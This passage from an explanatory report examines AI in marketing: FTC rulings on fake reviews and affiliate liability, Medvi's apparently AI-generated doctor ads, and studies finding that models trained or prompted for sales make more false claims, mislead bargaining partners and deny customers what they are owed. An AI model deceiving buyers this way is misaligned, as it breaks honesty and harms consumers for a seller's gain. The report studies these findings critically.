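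A real customer's story would make the ad easier to defend. A man of 60 who did lose ten pounds might let the company use his words but prefer not to appear on camera. An avatar could speak for him if the ad clearly disclosed that the person on screen was not the customer. NAD's objection would then be much weaker, because someone did use the product. The avatar would still have to resemble him in the ways that matter to buyers. In one of the FTC's examples, a person who went from 300 pounds to 250 gives a truthful testimonial, but the seller illustrates it with a picture of someone who weighs about 100 pounds. The picture is deceptive because it exaggerates what the product did.

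According to Loeb & Loeb, New York also requires ads that run there to disclose the use of a synthetic performer who appears to be a real human being. A checker that approves the video once it finds the words "AI-generated" has checked for that disclosure, but not for evidence that the product causes weight loss or that ten pounds is a typical result.

### A summary of real reviews

AI can also mislead without inventing anyone. Suppose Larkmoor, the fictional supplement seller, has 200 genuine reviews of its capsule. Fifty mention blood sugar; 35 of those report a fall and 15 report no change. Larkmoor's drafting agent summarizes the reviews at the top of the product page as "Customers report lower blood sugar."

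Most of the fake-review ban fits this case poorly, since the customers are real and the summary doesn't pretend to be one person's review. The Guides fit better. Under them, advertisers should not edit or organize reviews in a way that misrepresents what customers think, whether or not the reviews count as endorsements. Sellers also may not reword an endorsement so that it changes the endorser's opinion. Leaving out the 15 customers who saw no change probably goes against both provisions.

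Larkmoor could correct the line to "35 of the 50 customers who mentioned blood sugar said it fell." That would be a fair count of the reviews but would still suggest that the capsule works. By featuring the reviews in its own marketing, Larkmoor would be making a health claim, and customers' reports can't support one. An AI checker that compared the summary with the reviews would find no mistake.

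A summary can also omit disclosures. If 60 of the 200 reviewers disclosed that they received free capsules, those disclosures disappear when the agent merges the reviews. The FTC takes a similar view of star ratings: if incentivized reviews materially raise an average, the seller will probably need to disclose that to people who see only the average.

### A ranking written for commission

Suppose one of Larkmoor's affiliates has an AI agent write and update a page called "Best Blood Sugar Supplements" and tells it to maximize income. Larkmoor pays a commission of $40 per sale, and a rival pays $15. When the page ranks Larkmoor's capsule first, 1,000 visitors buy 20 bottles of it, which earns the affiliate $800. When the page ranks the rival's product first, 1,000 visitors buy 30 bottles of that, which earns $450. The agent ranks Larkmoor first, although visitors bought more of the rival's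 product.

The FTC gives the example of a headphone review site that takes money from manufacturers in return for higher rankings. The ranking is deceptive, and the site's operator is liable. A manufacturer that paid may also be liable. Disclosing the payments is not enough, because they determine the order. If the site only earns affiliate commissions, and these don't affect the ranking, a clear disclosure is enough. The FTC also considers it misleading to use a method that ranks products higher because their sellers have a relationship with the site.

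The affiliate's page is a deceptive ranking because the agent ordered the products by the commission they paid, even though Larkmoor never bought first place and no person decided to favor it. The usual disclosure, "We may earn a commission," would therefore be inadequate. A checker would need the agent's instructions and the commission rates to judge the page, and an outsider will rarely have them. The affiliate can avoid the problem by withholding commission data from whatever produces the ranking.

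The case would be simpler if Larkmoor secretly controlled the site, because the reviews rule bans company-controlled sites that pose as independent. The Guides include a similar example, in which a trampoline maker sets up its own "independent" trampoline institute.

### The maker of a review-writing tool

In these cases the FTC can hold a seller or an affiliate responsible. The company that supplied the AI is less directly involved. The FTC tested whether such a company could also be held responsible when it brought a case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, but it later reversed its position.

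Rytr was one of five companies the FTC targeted in September 2024 in a sweep called Operation AI Comply, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. Its service could produce detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort from the user. In its complaint, the FTC said that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of them. It argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers, and that it was unfair to sell a service that could generate so many reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and the order the Commission approved on December 16, 2024 banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials.

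Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, since someone might use any of them to make a false ad. He also warned that treating a tool as illegal because of possible fraud could stifle a promising technology early in its development.

Ferguson later became chair, and on December 22, 2025 the Commission voted 2–0, with Rytr's consent, to set the order aside. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which required it to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. But the Commission's main reason, given in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, was its legal conclusion that the complaint had never described a violation.

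The order sets out three situations in which a company can break the law by supplying the means of deception: it supplies deceptive marketing material to sellers who pass it on, it sells something inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that its customer will use the product to deceive. The Commission found none of them in the complaint against Rytr. The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material, and the tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. The complaint also did not allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

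The unfairness argument failed for similar reasons. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The Commission saw no evidence of injury. It also rejected the complaint's assertion that the service had little or no legitimate use.

Even so, the majority in 2024 had a serious argument. Courts have long held that a company can violate Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive. Someone may want help wording an honest review of one product, but hardly anyone has real experience of a thousand products. A vendor that sees such numbers in its own records arguably has reason to ask what the reviews are for. But the complaint lacked proof, because it did not connect those reviews to a single misled buyer. A better investigation might have found that proof, and no court has ruled on the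 theory as it applied to Rytr.

Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) concludes from the reversal and the December warning letters that the FTC is shifting its enforcement from AI tools to the people who publish fake reviews. The agency's own announcement supports this reading, because in it the FTC said it would continue to hold accountable those who use AI to break the law.

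The reversal gives less protection to a vendor whose agent writes a false claim and publishes it unread than to one whose customers might misuse a general tool. The Commission distinguished Rytr from suppliers of deceptive marketing material partly because any deception would have been the subscriber's doing. A vendor whose agent runs the whole campaign would find that harder to argue, although the seller who deployed the agent would still be the more obvious target.

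### How commissions reward overclaiming

Affiliates have a direct financial reason to exaggerate. The leading American case on this is the Second Circuit's *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016). LeadClick ran a network of affiliates and placed ads for LeanSpa, which sold weight-loss and "colon cleanse" products. Judge Chin explained that LeanSpa typically paid LeadClick $35 to $45 each time an affiliate's ad led someone to sign up for a free trial. LeadClick passed 80 to 90 percent of this on to the affiliate and kept the rest.

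Suppose a seller pays $40 for each sign-up, of which the affiliate receives $32 and the network $8. An honest page persuades 1 percent of its 10,000 visitors to sign up, while a page with an invented product test persuades 2 percent. The false page raises the affiliate's income from $3,200 to $6,400 and the network's from $800 to $1,600. The seller pays more but gains 100 extra customers. All three firms do better from the false page unless somebody penalizes them.

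Many of LeadClick's affiliates used fake news sites, with logos, pictures of supposed reporters, accounts of product tests and comments from invented customers. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people to LeanSpa through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites.

LeadClick argued that it was not liable because it had not created the deceptive content. The court held instead that a company violates the FTC Act if it knows about a deception and either takes part in it directly or has the authority to control it and lets it continue. LeadClick did both. Its employees knew about the fake sites, recruited their owners and told one affiliate that "News Style landers are totally fine." Another affiliate, nervous about a state lawsuit against a different network, considered removing the reporter's photograph. An employee advised him to keep it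 and add the word "advertorial." One employee suggested that losing 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks would sound more realistic than a larger number.

LeadClick chose which affiliates could promote each product, and its standard contract required them to submit their pages for approval. This made LeadClick a checker of the affiliates' claims, but its staff also edited those claims to make them more believable and bring in more sign-ups. LeanSpa accounted for about 85 percent of the division's sales by 2011.

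The court upheld an order requiring LeadClick to give up the $11.9 million it had received from LeanSpa, and denied the company the immunity that protects some online intermediaries. According to the FTC, this was the first time a federal appeals court had held the operator of an affiliate network liable for deception by its marketers.

A network would be taking a risk if it stopped reviewing pages to avoid knowing what they contain. The court said that LeadClick, as manager of its network, had a responsibility to ensure that its affiliates' ads were not deceptive, and under the Guides an intermediary may be liable for what it should have known. A seller has even less to gain from avoiding that knowledge, since it can be liable for an affiliate's claim without knowing about it.

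### What a seller must do about its affiliates

Under the Guides, sellers should tell their endorsers not to make misleading statements and to disclose any connection to the seller that the audience would not expect. Sellers should also monitor what endorsers publish, remedy violations and act to prevent new ones. Doing this in good faith does not guarantee that a seller will avoid an FTC case, but the FTC expects it to reduce the odds of one and the number of deceptive claims.

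For Larkmoor, this means training its 50 affiliates on which claims the evidence supports. Larkmoor should tell them specifically that it has no trial of the capsule and that nobody may write that the capsule lowers blood sugar, rather than just telling them to follow the law. The reviewing agent's weekly scan counts as monitoring, but if an affiliate's own agent rewrites its page every day, the scan will cover only one version in seven. Larkmoor also has to respond to what the scan finds. If the agent flags a page for three weeks running and the marketing director keeps paying the affiliate, the log will be evidence against the company. A court might have to decide whether a warning that no employee read counts as knowledge.

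Withholding commission on sales from a page that broke the rules would directly reduce the incentive to break them. In the earlier example, the invented test raises the affiliate's commission by $3,200, to $6,400. If the affiliate lost the whole $6,400 when caught, the false page would earn less on average than an honest one as long as the chance of detection was above one half. Below that, the false page would still earn more on average, and Larkmoor would need a larger penalty or a better scan.

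In October 2026, FTC staff sent warning letters to 25 companies that market health plans or generate sales leads for them, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Warns 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers and Lead Generators Over Deceptive Advertising* (2026). Lead generators, like affiliates, find customers for someone else's product.

### The doctors who advertised Medvi

Medvi, the weight-loss drug marketer in the dispute over an affiliate's website described earlier, also benefited from ads featuring doctors who seem never to have existed. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, searched Meta's public ad library on April 3 and found more than 5,000 active results for the company's name. Many ran under the names of apparently fabricated physicians, including "Professor Albust Dongledore" and "Dr. Robert Whitworth," whose Facebook page was categorized as an entertainment website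 and gave an address that does not appear to exist. Several of these personas recited identical scripts.

The *Business Insider* investigation that Buntz summarizes linked many of the doctor profiles to affiliates and found signs of AI generation, including garbled text and watermarks from Google's Gemini. Gallagher, Medvi's founder, told the outlet that "maybe 30%" of the company's advertising went through affiliates. He said Medvi's policy was to disclose that a doctor was an actor or AI, or not to use such portrayals, and that the company worked to take down affiliates' ads that broke the policy. After the outlet raised the matter with him, the number of active ads related to Medvi fell to about 2,800. The drop suggests that someone could have acted sooner, but it does not show whether Medvi, its affiliates or Meta removed the ads.

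Medvi disclosed at the bottom of its website that people in its ads might be "actors or AI portraying doctors." By the FTC's standard this was the wrong place, because a person could watch a Facebook ad without visiting the site, let alone reading to the end. Better placement would not have solved the problem of expertise, because an ad that presents someone as a medical expert implies that a qualified person has evaluated the product.

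Gallagher compared the images to the stock photographs of doctors that advertisers have used for years. The comparison has some merit for an anonymous figure in a white coat who makes no recommendation, but it doesn't work for a named physician who endorses a prescription drug, because viewers will take the endorsement as a doctor's opinion.

On April 8 Medvi said that it had only recently learned of ads with possibly AI-generated practitioners and that it now prohibited them. Buntz points out that Gallagher was already publicly defending such images by April 3. Harrison Dupré found that a page on Medvi's domain still showed AI-generated doctors in Medvi lab coats when the company issued its statement. Anyone blaming an affiliate for that page would have to explain how it got onto the company's site.

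A lawsuit filed in California in March 2026 could make Medvi pay for its affiliates' spam, though not for their use of fake doctors. One of the emails, headed "This might be the easiest way to start Ozempic," contained a link with tracking codes that led to a Medvi page. The suit seeks $1,000 per unlawful email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. If 100,000 people each received one such email, the damages would be $100 million, more than eight times what LeadClick had to give up.

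## Whether AI trained to sell makes more false claims

Commissions give human affiliates a reason to exaggerate, and training an AI model on sales can make it exaggerate too, even if nobody wants false claims. Suppose a model writes two pitches for every product, and 2 percent of its pitches contain a false claim. Shoppers read both and choose one. When only one of the two contains a false claim, 60 percent of shoppers choose it because it makes the product sound better. The developer then trains the model to write like the pitches shoppers chose. About 2.4 percent of those pitches contain a false claim, so the model's rate rises from 2 to 2.4 percent. After ten rounds of this training, the rate is about 11 percent.

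The result depends on the shoppers. If they were suspicious and only 40 percent chose the false pitch, each round of training would make the model more truthful. The model drifts toward falsehood only if shoppers prefer the stronger pitch, the stronger pitch is more often untrue, and shoppers can't tell when it is.

An agent's copy can drift in this way without any training. When Larkmoor's drafting agent tests several versions of a line and keeps the one that draws the most clicks, the copy changes much as it would with training, although the underlying model stays the same. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that marketers already use such tests to find effective slogans, and that developers could use click-through rates to quickly make a model more persuasive.

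Jones and Bergen also distinguish incidental falsehoods, such as a detail the model makes up, from strategic deception, which depends on a reward or an instruction. Both harm buyers, but removing the pressure to sell would reduce only strategic deception.

### The Moloch's Bargain experiment

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models on buyers' choices. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used 1,024 product descriptions from Amazon's electronics category for training and a different 1,024 for testing, and prompted the models to write a one-paragraph sales pitch "while staying true to the provided description."

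OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the buyers by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. One sample biography describes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two pitches, wrote down thoughts about them and chose which product to buy.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the pitch that most buyers preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the buyers' thoughts about the two pitches. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether the pitches misrepresented the test products.

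In the table, the excess win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a trained model's pitch beat its untrained version's, minus 50. The last column scales the judge's rates up to a million ads.

| Model | Excess win rate | Pitches flagged as misrepresentation | Relative increase | Flagged per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% | – | 9,100 |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 1.43% | 57.1% | 14,300 |
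| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 1.27% | 39.6% | 12,700 |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% | – | 22,800 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.41% | 5.7% | 24,100 |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.60% | 14.0% | 26,000 |

One of the products was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch made no claim about the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials," and after text feedback it described "soft and flexible silicone material." The case may well be silicone, but the product description never mentioned it, so neither the model nor a seller who published the pitch without checking would have any basis for the claim.

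El and Zou also tested some of the pitches on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products. Each pair had one pitch from untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and participants chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent. This is close to the result with simulated buyers, which makes the simulation more credible as a measure of what people like.

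The human test doesn't show that people were choosing false claims. If 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches misrepresent the product, only one or two of the 49 would have done so. Most of the preference must then have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A seller could probably remove the false claims and keep most of the advantage.

### What the headline figures measure

El and Zou summarize the sales experiment as a 6.3 percent increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

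The 6.3 figure is the amount by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50 percent after rejection fine-tuning, when its pitches won 56.26 percent of contests against the untrained model's. Every simulated buyer had to choose one of the two products, so the experiment could not show whether total sales would rise. The 14.0 percent figure is a relative increase after text feedback, when the share of flagged pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about a third of a percentage point. The two figures are wrongly paired because they come from different training methods. For Llama, rejection fine-tuning gave an excess win rate of 6.26 points and a 5.7 percent increase in flagged pitches, while text feedback gave 5.93 points and a 14.0 percent increase.

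The idea that models trade accuracy for sales fits Qwen even less well. Its flagged pitches rose by 57.1 percent after rejection fine-tuning, but it won almost no extra contests. El and Zou acknowledge that the link between sales and misrepresentation is less clear for Qwen.

The increases are also small enough for chance to matter. Each rate is the average of three runs of the judge. In two runs, the judge flagged 2.54 percent of pitches from both untrained Llama and the text-feedback version. The entire 14 percent increase comes from the other run, where the judge flagged 1.76 percent of pitches from untrained Llama and 2.73 percent from the text-feedback version.

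El and Zou found more support for this when they repeated the experiment with a different set of simulated buyers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama's rate after text feedback rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and it was higher in all three runs. Across both audiences, both models and both training methods, the rate rose in all eight comparisons, from an average of 1.70 percent to 2.06 percent. Training on buyers' choices probably made these models slightly less truthful, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

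The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Its verdicts matched human annotation on 18 of 20 sales pitches, and it raised no false alarms on the ten clean ones. But ten clean pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which could account for every pitch it flagged from untrained Qwen. The judge was also asked whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct, rather than whether the pitch itself contained a false statement. If it took the question literally, it might pass a pitch that made up what a product is made of.

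If the rates are roughly right, a million pitches from untrained Llama would include 22,800 that misrepresent the product, and training it with text feedback would add 3,200. With a checker that misses 20 percent of misrepresentations, 5,200 would reach buyers instead of 4,560. That increase matters, but a seller who used cheap AI writing to publish twice as many ads would do far more damage, because the second million would include another 22,800 misrepresentations even without sales training.

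### Telling a model to sell

Most companies write instructions for models rather than train their own, and an instruction to increase sales could have a similar effect. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to code 15 online shop components, such as shopping carts, deal banners and membership cancellation pages. They generated each component six times per model under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,080 components. Designers then labeled the deceptive designs in them.

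The baseline prompt didn't mention anyone's interests, and 52.5 percent of the components generated with it contained at least one deceptive design. A second prompt added nine business goals, including higher revenue, larger orders and fewer abandoned carts. The share rose to 68.3 percent, although the prompt contained no instruction to deceive. With a third prompt, which listed principles of usable design such as clear feedback and consistency, the share was 46.7 percent, not significantly different from the baseline.

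These figures are much higher than the misrepresentation rates in *Moloch's Bargain*, largely because Chen and colleagues defined deception more broadly. They counted a red or green button as deceptive if the model had chosen the color to stir an emotion and encourage a purchase. Color accounted for 226 of the roughly 1,060 deceptive designs they found. Some of the others were closer to misleading claims, such as product lists that showed high ratings but not the number of raters. Hiding or delaying information in this way was rare, with 37 instances. Most of the extra deceptive designs under the business prompt were visual tricks, so the study is better evidence that sales goals make a model pushier than that they make it state falsehoods.

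In a second study, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with further instructions, using two of the models and six of the components. The baseline here was 54.2 percent. Telling the models to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs lowered it to 48.6 percent, and giving them twelve principles based on human values, including informed consent and users' economic interests, lowered it to 38.9 percent. The differences among the prompts were not statistically significant, but they suggest that a seller should spell out what honest treatment of customers means rather than just forbid deception.

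### Bargaining and customer service

The closest independent test of the training mechanism is *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which AI buyers and sellers haggled over everyday goods such as rice and soap by exchanging price offers and messages. The seller had a private minimum price and the buyer a private maximum. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible from each deal, with no reward for lying. Another model then rated how honest each agent was about its own price limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against its own interest.

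Training the seller raised its prices and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price was more than the goods were worth to the buyer. The drop in honesty also appeared in tests with more expensive goods, and a second AI judge confirmed it.

The seller became less honest as it learned to bargain harder, but the dishonesty may not have been what raised its prices. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the numerical offers, the trained seller still got higher prices but closed far fewer deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the seller relied mainly on aggressive offers.

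They also tested larger models without any extra training. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.11 on the honesty scale and GPT-5.5 about 1.36, so both often misled the other side. But many people expect a seller to hide the lowest price they would accept, and the experiment didn't test for false statements about what the product does.

Some recent models do much better when honesty means telling a customer what they are owed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in customer service jobs, such as handling refunds, insurance claims and subscription cancellations. Before each conversation, the model answered a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. The researchers then gave it a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. They counted only the cases where the model had answered the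 question correctly, so ignorance could not explain a denial.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made false claims in less than 2 percent of these cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 36 to 39 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 52 to 54 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in *Moloch's Bargain*, made false claims in 47 to 50 percent. But Llama misrepresented only about 2 percent of the electronics it pitched, so a model's rate on one task is weak evidence of its rate on another.

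These results partly answer the objection that *Moloch's Bargain* used only small models. Some larger models resist commercial pressure almost completely, but others do not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, although it is much newer. For a seller such as Larkmoor, the choice of model could matter more than whether it was trained to sell.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the customer service study, also reports results from training a few open models. Rewarding answers that favored the company did not clearly increase false claims, while training on honest answers reduced them. The researchers used little training data, so a larger effort might have had a different result. Still, the findings are evidence that training for business goals does not always make a model dishonest.

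### A trial on live shopping sites

The best field evidence comes from sales chats rather than ads. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomized trial run from May to September 2026 on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Visitors saw a chat agent called Javo, an agent based on GPT-5.2, or no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with human staff instead.

Javo's training would be expected to make false claims more likely. Its developers trained an open model on 4.6 million real commercial conversations and taught it to prefer replies that had come before a booking, a stated intention to buy or other progress toward a sale. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's rate of sales, bookings and leads was 21.6 percent higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's.

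Javo also made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2. Human auditors, who did not know which agent had written each message, found them in 0.15 percent of Javo's messages and 0.56 percent of GPT-5.2's. Both rates are low, but at the higher one, 5,600 of every million messages would contain unsupported claims.

Javo's developers had trained it to be accurate as well as to sell. They included 34,000 examples that taught it, among other things, not to make claims absent from the site's catalog. A version of Javo without those examples scored 7.13 out of 10 on a test with simulated customers, compared with 7.01 for the full version. The gap is within the margin of error, so the accuracy training reduced sales little, if at all. Tannenbaum doesn't report how many unsupported claims the version without those examples made, which would show the effect of sales training alone.

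There are two other reasons for caution. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and reports no independent review of the statistics. The auditors also compared each claim with the site's own data, not with the underlying evidence. If Larkmoor's catalog stated that its capsule was "clinically shown to lower blood sugar," an agent could repeat the line and the auditors would not count it as unsupported.

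### Whether false claims cost the seller money

A seller who misleads customers may lose money through returns, complaints and bad reviews. A model trained on profit after these costs might therefore learn to be honest. The simulated buyers in *Moloch's Bargain* never received the product, so they could not punish a seller for misleading them. El and Zou acknowledge that real buyers can use outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the effect they found.

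The trial of Javo is consistent with this. Customers returned 4.0 percent of orders in the group offered Javo and 4.1 percent in the group with no agent, and complaints were slightly lower with Javo. Tannenbaum also cites an earlier field experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which a chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3 percent without worsening returns or ratings.

Returns are a better check on some claims than on others. A customer who orders a silicone watch case and receives a hard plastic one will notice immediately. Someone who takes a capsule for blood sugar may never find out whether it worked, since blood sugar also varies with food, exercise and medication. They may even leave a good review. A low return rate is weak evidence that a health claim is true, so training a model on returns would do little to discourage false health claims.

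Competition can also weaken the penalty. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates an online market in which AI sellers face financial pressure. When the market combined seller reputations with warrants, a form of guarantee, deception fell almost to zero among sellers facing higher platform fees or heavy debts. But in a price war, deception was about as common with warrants as in a market that had only reputations.

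## How accurately AI checks marketing claims

El and Zou's experiment suggests that pressure to sell adds only a few false claims per thousand. If so, the number of false claims that reach buyers depends more on how many claims are made and how many false ones the checker misses. Researchers have tested AI checkers on three tasks. One is to decide whether a text breaks a written rule, such as a bank's requirement to state when a waived fee takes effect. Another is to recognize advertising that the poster has not disclosed. The hardest is to judge from the evidence whether a claim is true.

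An ad can pass two of these checks and fail the third. Suppose an influencer posts that Larkmoor's capsule is "clinically shown to lower blood sugar." The post is clearly labeled as an ad and uses none of the words that Larkmoor's style guide bans, but there has been no trial of the capsule.

### The steps of an automated check

A full check has five steps. Suppose Larkmoor's reviewing agent receives an email that reads "Clinically shown to lower blood sugar. Put the test strips away for good."

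1. The agent extracts the claims. The first sentence is an express claim. The second implies that people with diabetes can stop monitoring their blood sugar. If the agent overlooks that claim here, no later step will examine it.
2. It retrieves what it needs to test each claim, which may be rules from a policy manual or studies from a file or medical database.
3. It judges each claim against each rule or study. A study can support a claim, contradict it or not address it at all. Larkmoor's study of one ingredient does not address a claim about the capsule.
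4. It explains the verdict, ideally by citing the rule and quoting the passage that decided the matter.
5. It escalates doubtful or dangerous cases to a person, in this case Larkmoor's one compliance employee.

For the judging step, a company can put the text of its policy directly into a model's instructions instead of training a model on thousands of human-labeled decisions. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, point out that the company can then change a rule without retraining the model. The exact wording also matters more, because a prompt has to convey the whole policy by itself, whereas a few bad examples among thousands tend to average out. Even switching from paragraphs to bullet points can change a model's output.

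### A bank's written rules

Purpura and colleagues tested the retrieval and judging steps of the Capital One system separately. They started with 680 marketing emails and 460 requirements. In the retrieval step, a small model converts each text into a list of numbers and ranks the requirements by how closely they match the email. The top 50 included 89 percent of the relevant requirements on average. The system could therefore skip 410 comparisons per email, but it would miss about one in nine relevant requirements.

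The test of the judging step used 2,162 pairs in which a draft broke a requirement and 2,162 pairs with no violation. The best detector was right 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It flagged 74.0 percent of the violations (recall), and 64.4 percent of its flags were correct (precision).

The two steps together miss more violations than either does alone. If a violation has an 89 percent chance of passing the retrieval step and then a 74 percent chance of being detected, the system catches about 66 percent of violations and misses about 34 percent. In the earlier example, a checker with a 20 percent miss rate let through 20 of the 100 false claims Larkmoor drafted. With a 34 percent miss rate, 34 would reach buyers.

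High recall means little without precision. A smaller version of the detector had 92 percent recall but was right only half the time because it flagged nearly every draft.

A language model, rather than a person, decided which of the test drafts broke the rules. It rewrote compliant text to violate one requirement, changing as little as possible, and then wrote a justification. In a separate step, the model checked each draft again, and the researchers kept only those where it confirmed the violation. A similar process repaired the violating drafts to produce the compliant half of the test. This keeps the two halves alike in style, so a detector can't succeed by noticing superficial differences. But it also excludes any violation the model could not detect, and a checker built on a similar model might miss the same ones.

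The detectors were also very small by current standards, with one billion and three billion parameters. The smaller one never did noticeably better than guessing. The larger one scored 53 percent when trained to give only a verdict, and 66.5 percent after a different kind of training in which it wrote out its reasoning first. Larger models may do much better. Purpura and colleagues intend their system to work under human supervision.

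### What a flag is worth

Half of the pairs in the Capital One test were violations. Most of the claims a company drafts are probably lawful, so a flag would be much less likely to be correct in practice than in the test.

The paper's other figures imply that the detector has a false-alarm rate of about 41 percent. It flags 74 of every 100 violations. If those are 64.4 percent of all its flags, it raises about 115 flags in total, of which about 41 are false alarms. Because the test had equal numbers of violating and compliant pairs, those 41 come from 100 compliant pairs.

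Now suppose the same detector reads 10,000 claims, of which 1 percent are violations. It catches 74 of the 100 violations. It also flags 41 percent of the 9,900 lawful claims, or 4,059. Only 74 of its 4,133 flags are correct, which is about 2 percent. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*a*).

The table gives the results for 10,000 claims at a recall of 74 percent.

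| Share of claims that are violations | False-alarm rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 3,700 | 2,050 | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 740 | 3,690 | 17% |
| 1% | 41% | 74 | 4,059 | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 740 | 90 | 89% |
| 1% | 1% | 74 | 99 | 43% |

If 100 of 10,000 marketing claims are violations, cutting the checker's false-alarm rate from 41 to 1 percent raises the share of flags that are correct from 2 to 43 percent. At two minutes per flag, review time falls from 138 hours to less than six. The checker misses 26 violations either way, so buyers don't benefit directly. They may benefit indirectly, because a compliance employee who finds that 98 of 100 flags are wrong will probably stop reading them carefully.

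Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate per rule adds up when several rules apply to the same ad. In the retrieval test, about ten requirements applied to each email on average. If the detector's errors were independent, a 1 percent rate would give a compliant email about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰). At a 41 percent rate, nearly every compliant email would get at least one.

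### Larger models and smaller questions

Much larger models had mixed results on a test of British advertising rules. In *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) collected 126 rulings by the Advertising Standards Authority and used AI to generate images of the violations. They then edited these images into compliant versions that looked almost the same, for example by removing a forbidden element or adding a required one.

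When the prompt included the rules, Gemini 3.0 Pro caught 96.7 percent of the violations, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 85.3 percent, GPT-5.4 caught 70.6 percent, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini caught 36.8 percent. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

Gemini's low miss rate came with many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 70.3 out of 100. If its recall and F1 cover the same decisions, about 55 percent of its flags were correct, though the exact figure could differ because Kim and colleagues calculated F1 case by case. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 63.3 on F1 and GPT-5.4 scored 61.3.

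Kim and colleagues did better by splitting each rule into small questions. Until 2022, a gambling ad in Britain broke the rule on children only if it appealed to under-18s more than to adults. Under the new rule, an ad that appeals strongly to under-18s is a violation even if it appeals to adults just as much. The system turns the new rule into separate questions about whether a character, the text or the ad as a whole appeals strongly to minors, and whether the advertiser took steps to reduce the risk. The model answers each question, and ordinary code combines the answers. When the rule changes, the company only has to rebuild the questions.

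This method raised a 26-billion-parameter model's F1 on the advertising test from 57.1 to 74.9, higher than any of the eight large models that received the rules whole. The method also uses separate tools to detect objects and read text, so the gain can't all be attributed to splitting the rules. The model's recall was 69.8 percent, well below Gemini's, so a company that mainly fears missed violations might prefer Gemini and pay people to sort through the false alarms.

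The test covers only rules that a viewer can apply by looking at the ad, and it excludes images in which the violation was ambiguous. A strong result would suggest that a checker can detect the discarded insulin pen in Larkmoor's ad, but it would be little evidence that the checker has information about which trials Larkmoor has run.

Identifying the exact rule a text breaks is harder than noticing that it breaks one. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites earlier results for GPT-5.2 on a set of Reddit comments, half of which broke a rule of the community where they were posted. The model had to pick the broken rule or answer "none". It was right 54 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for always answering "none". When given only the comment, it identified the correct rule for about 41 percent of the violations.

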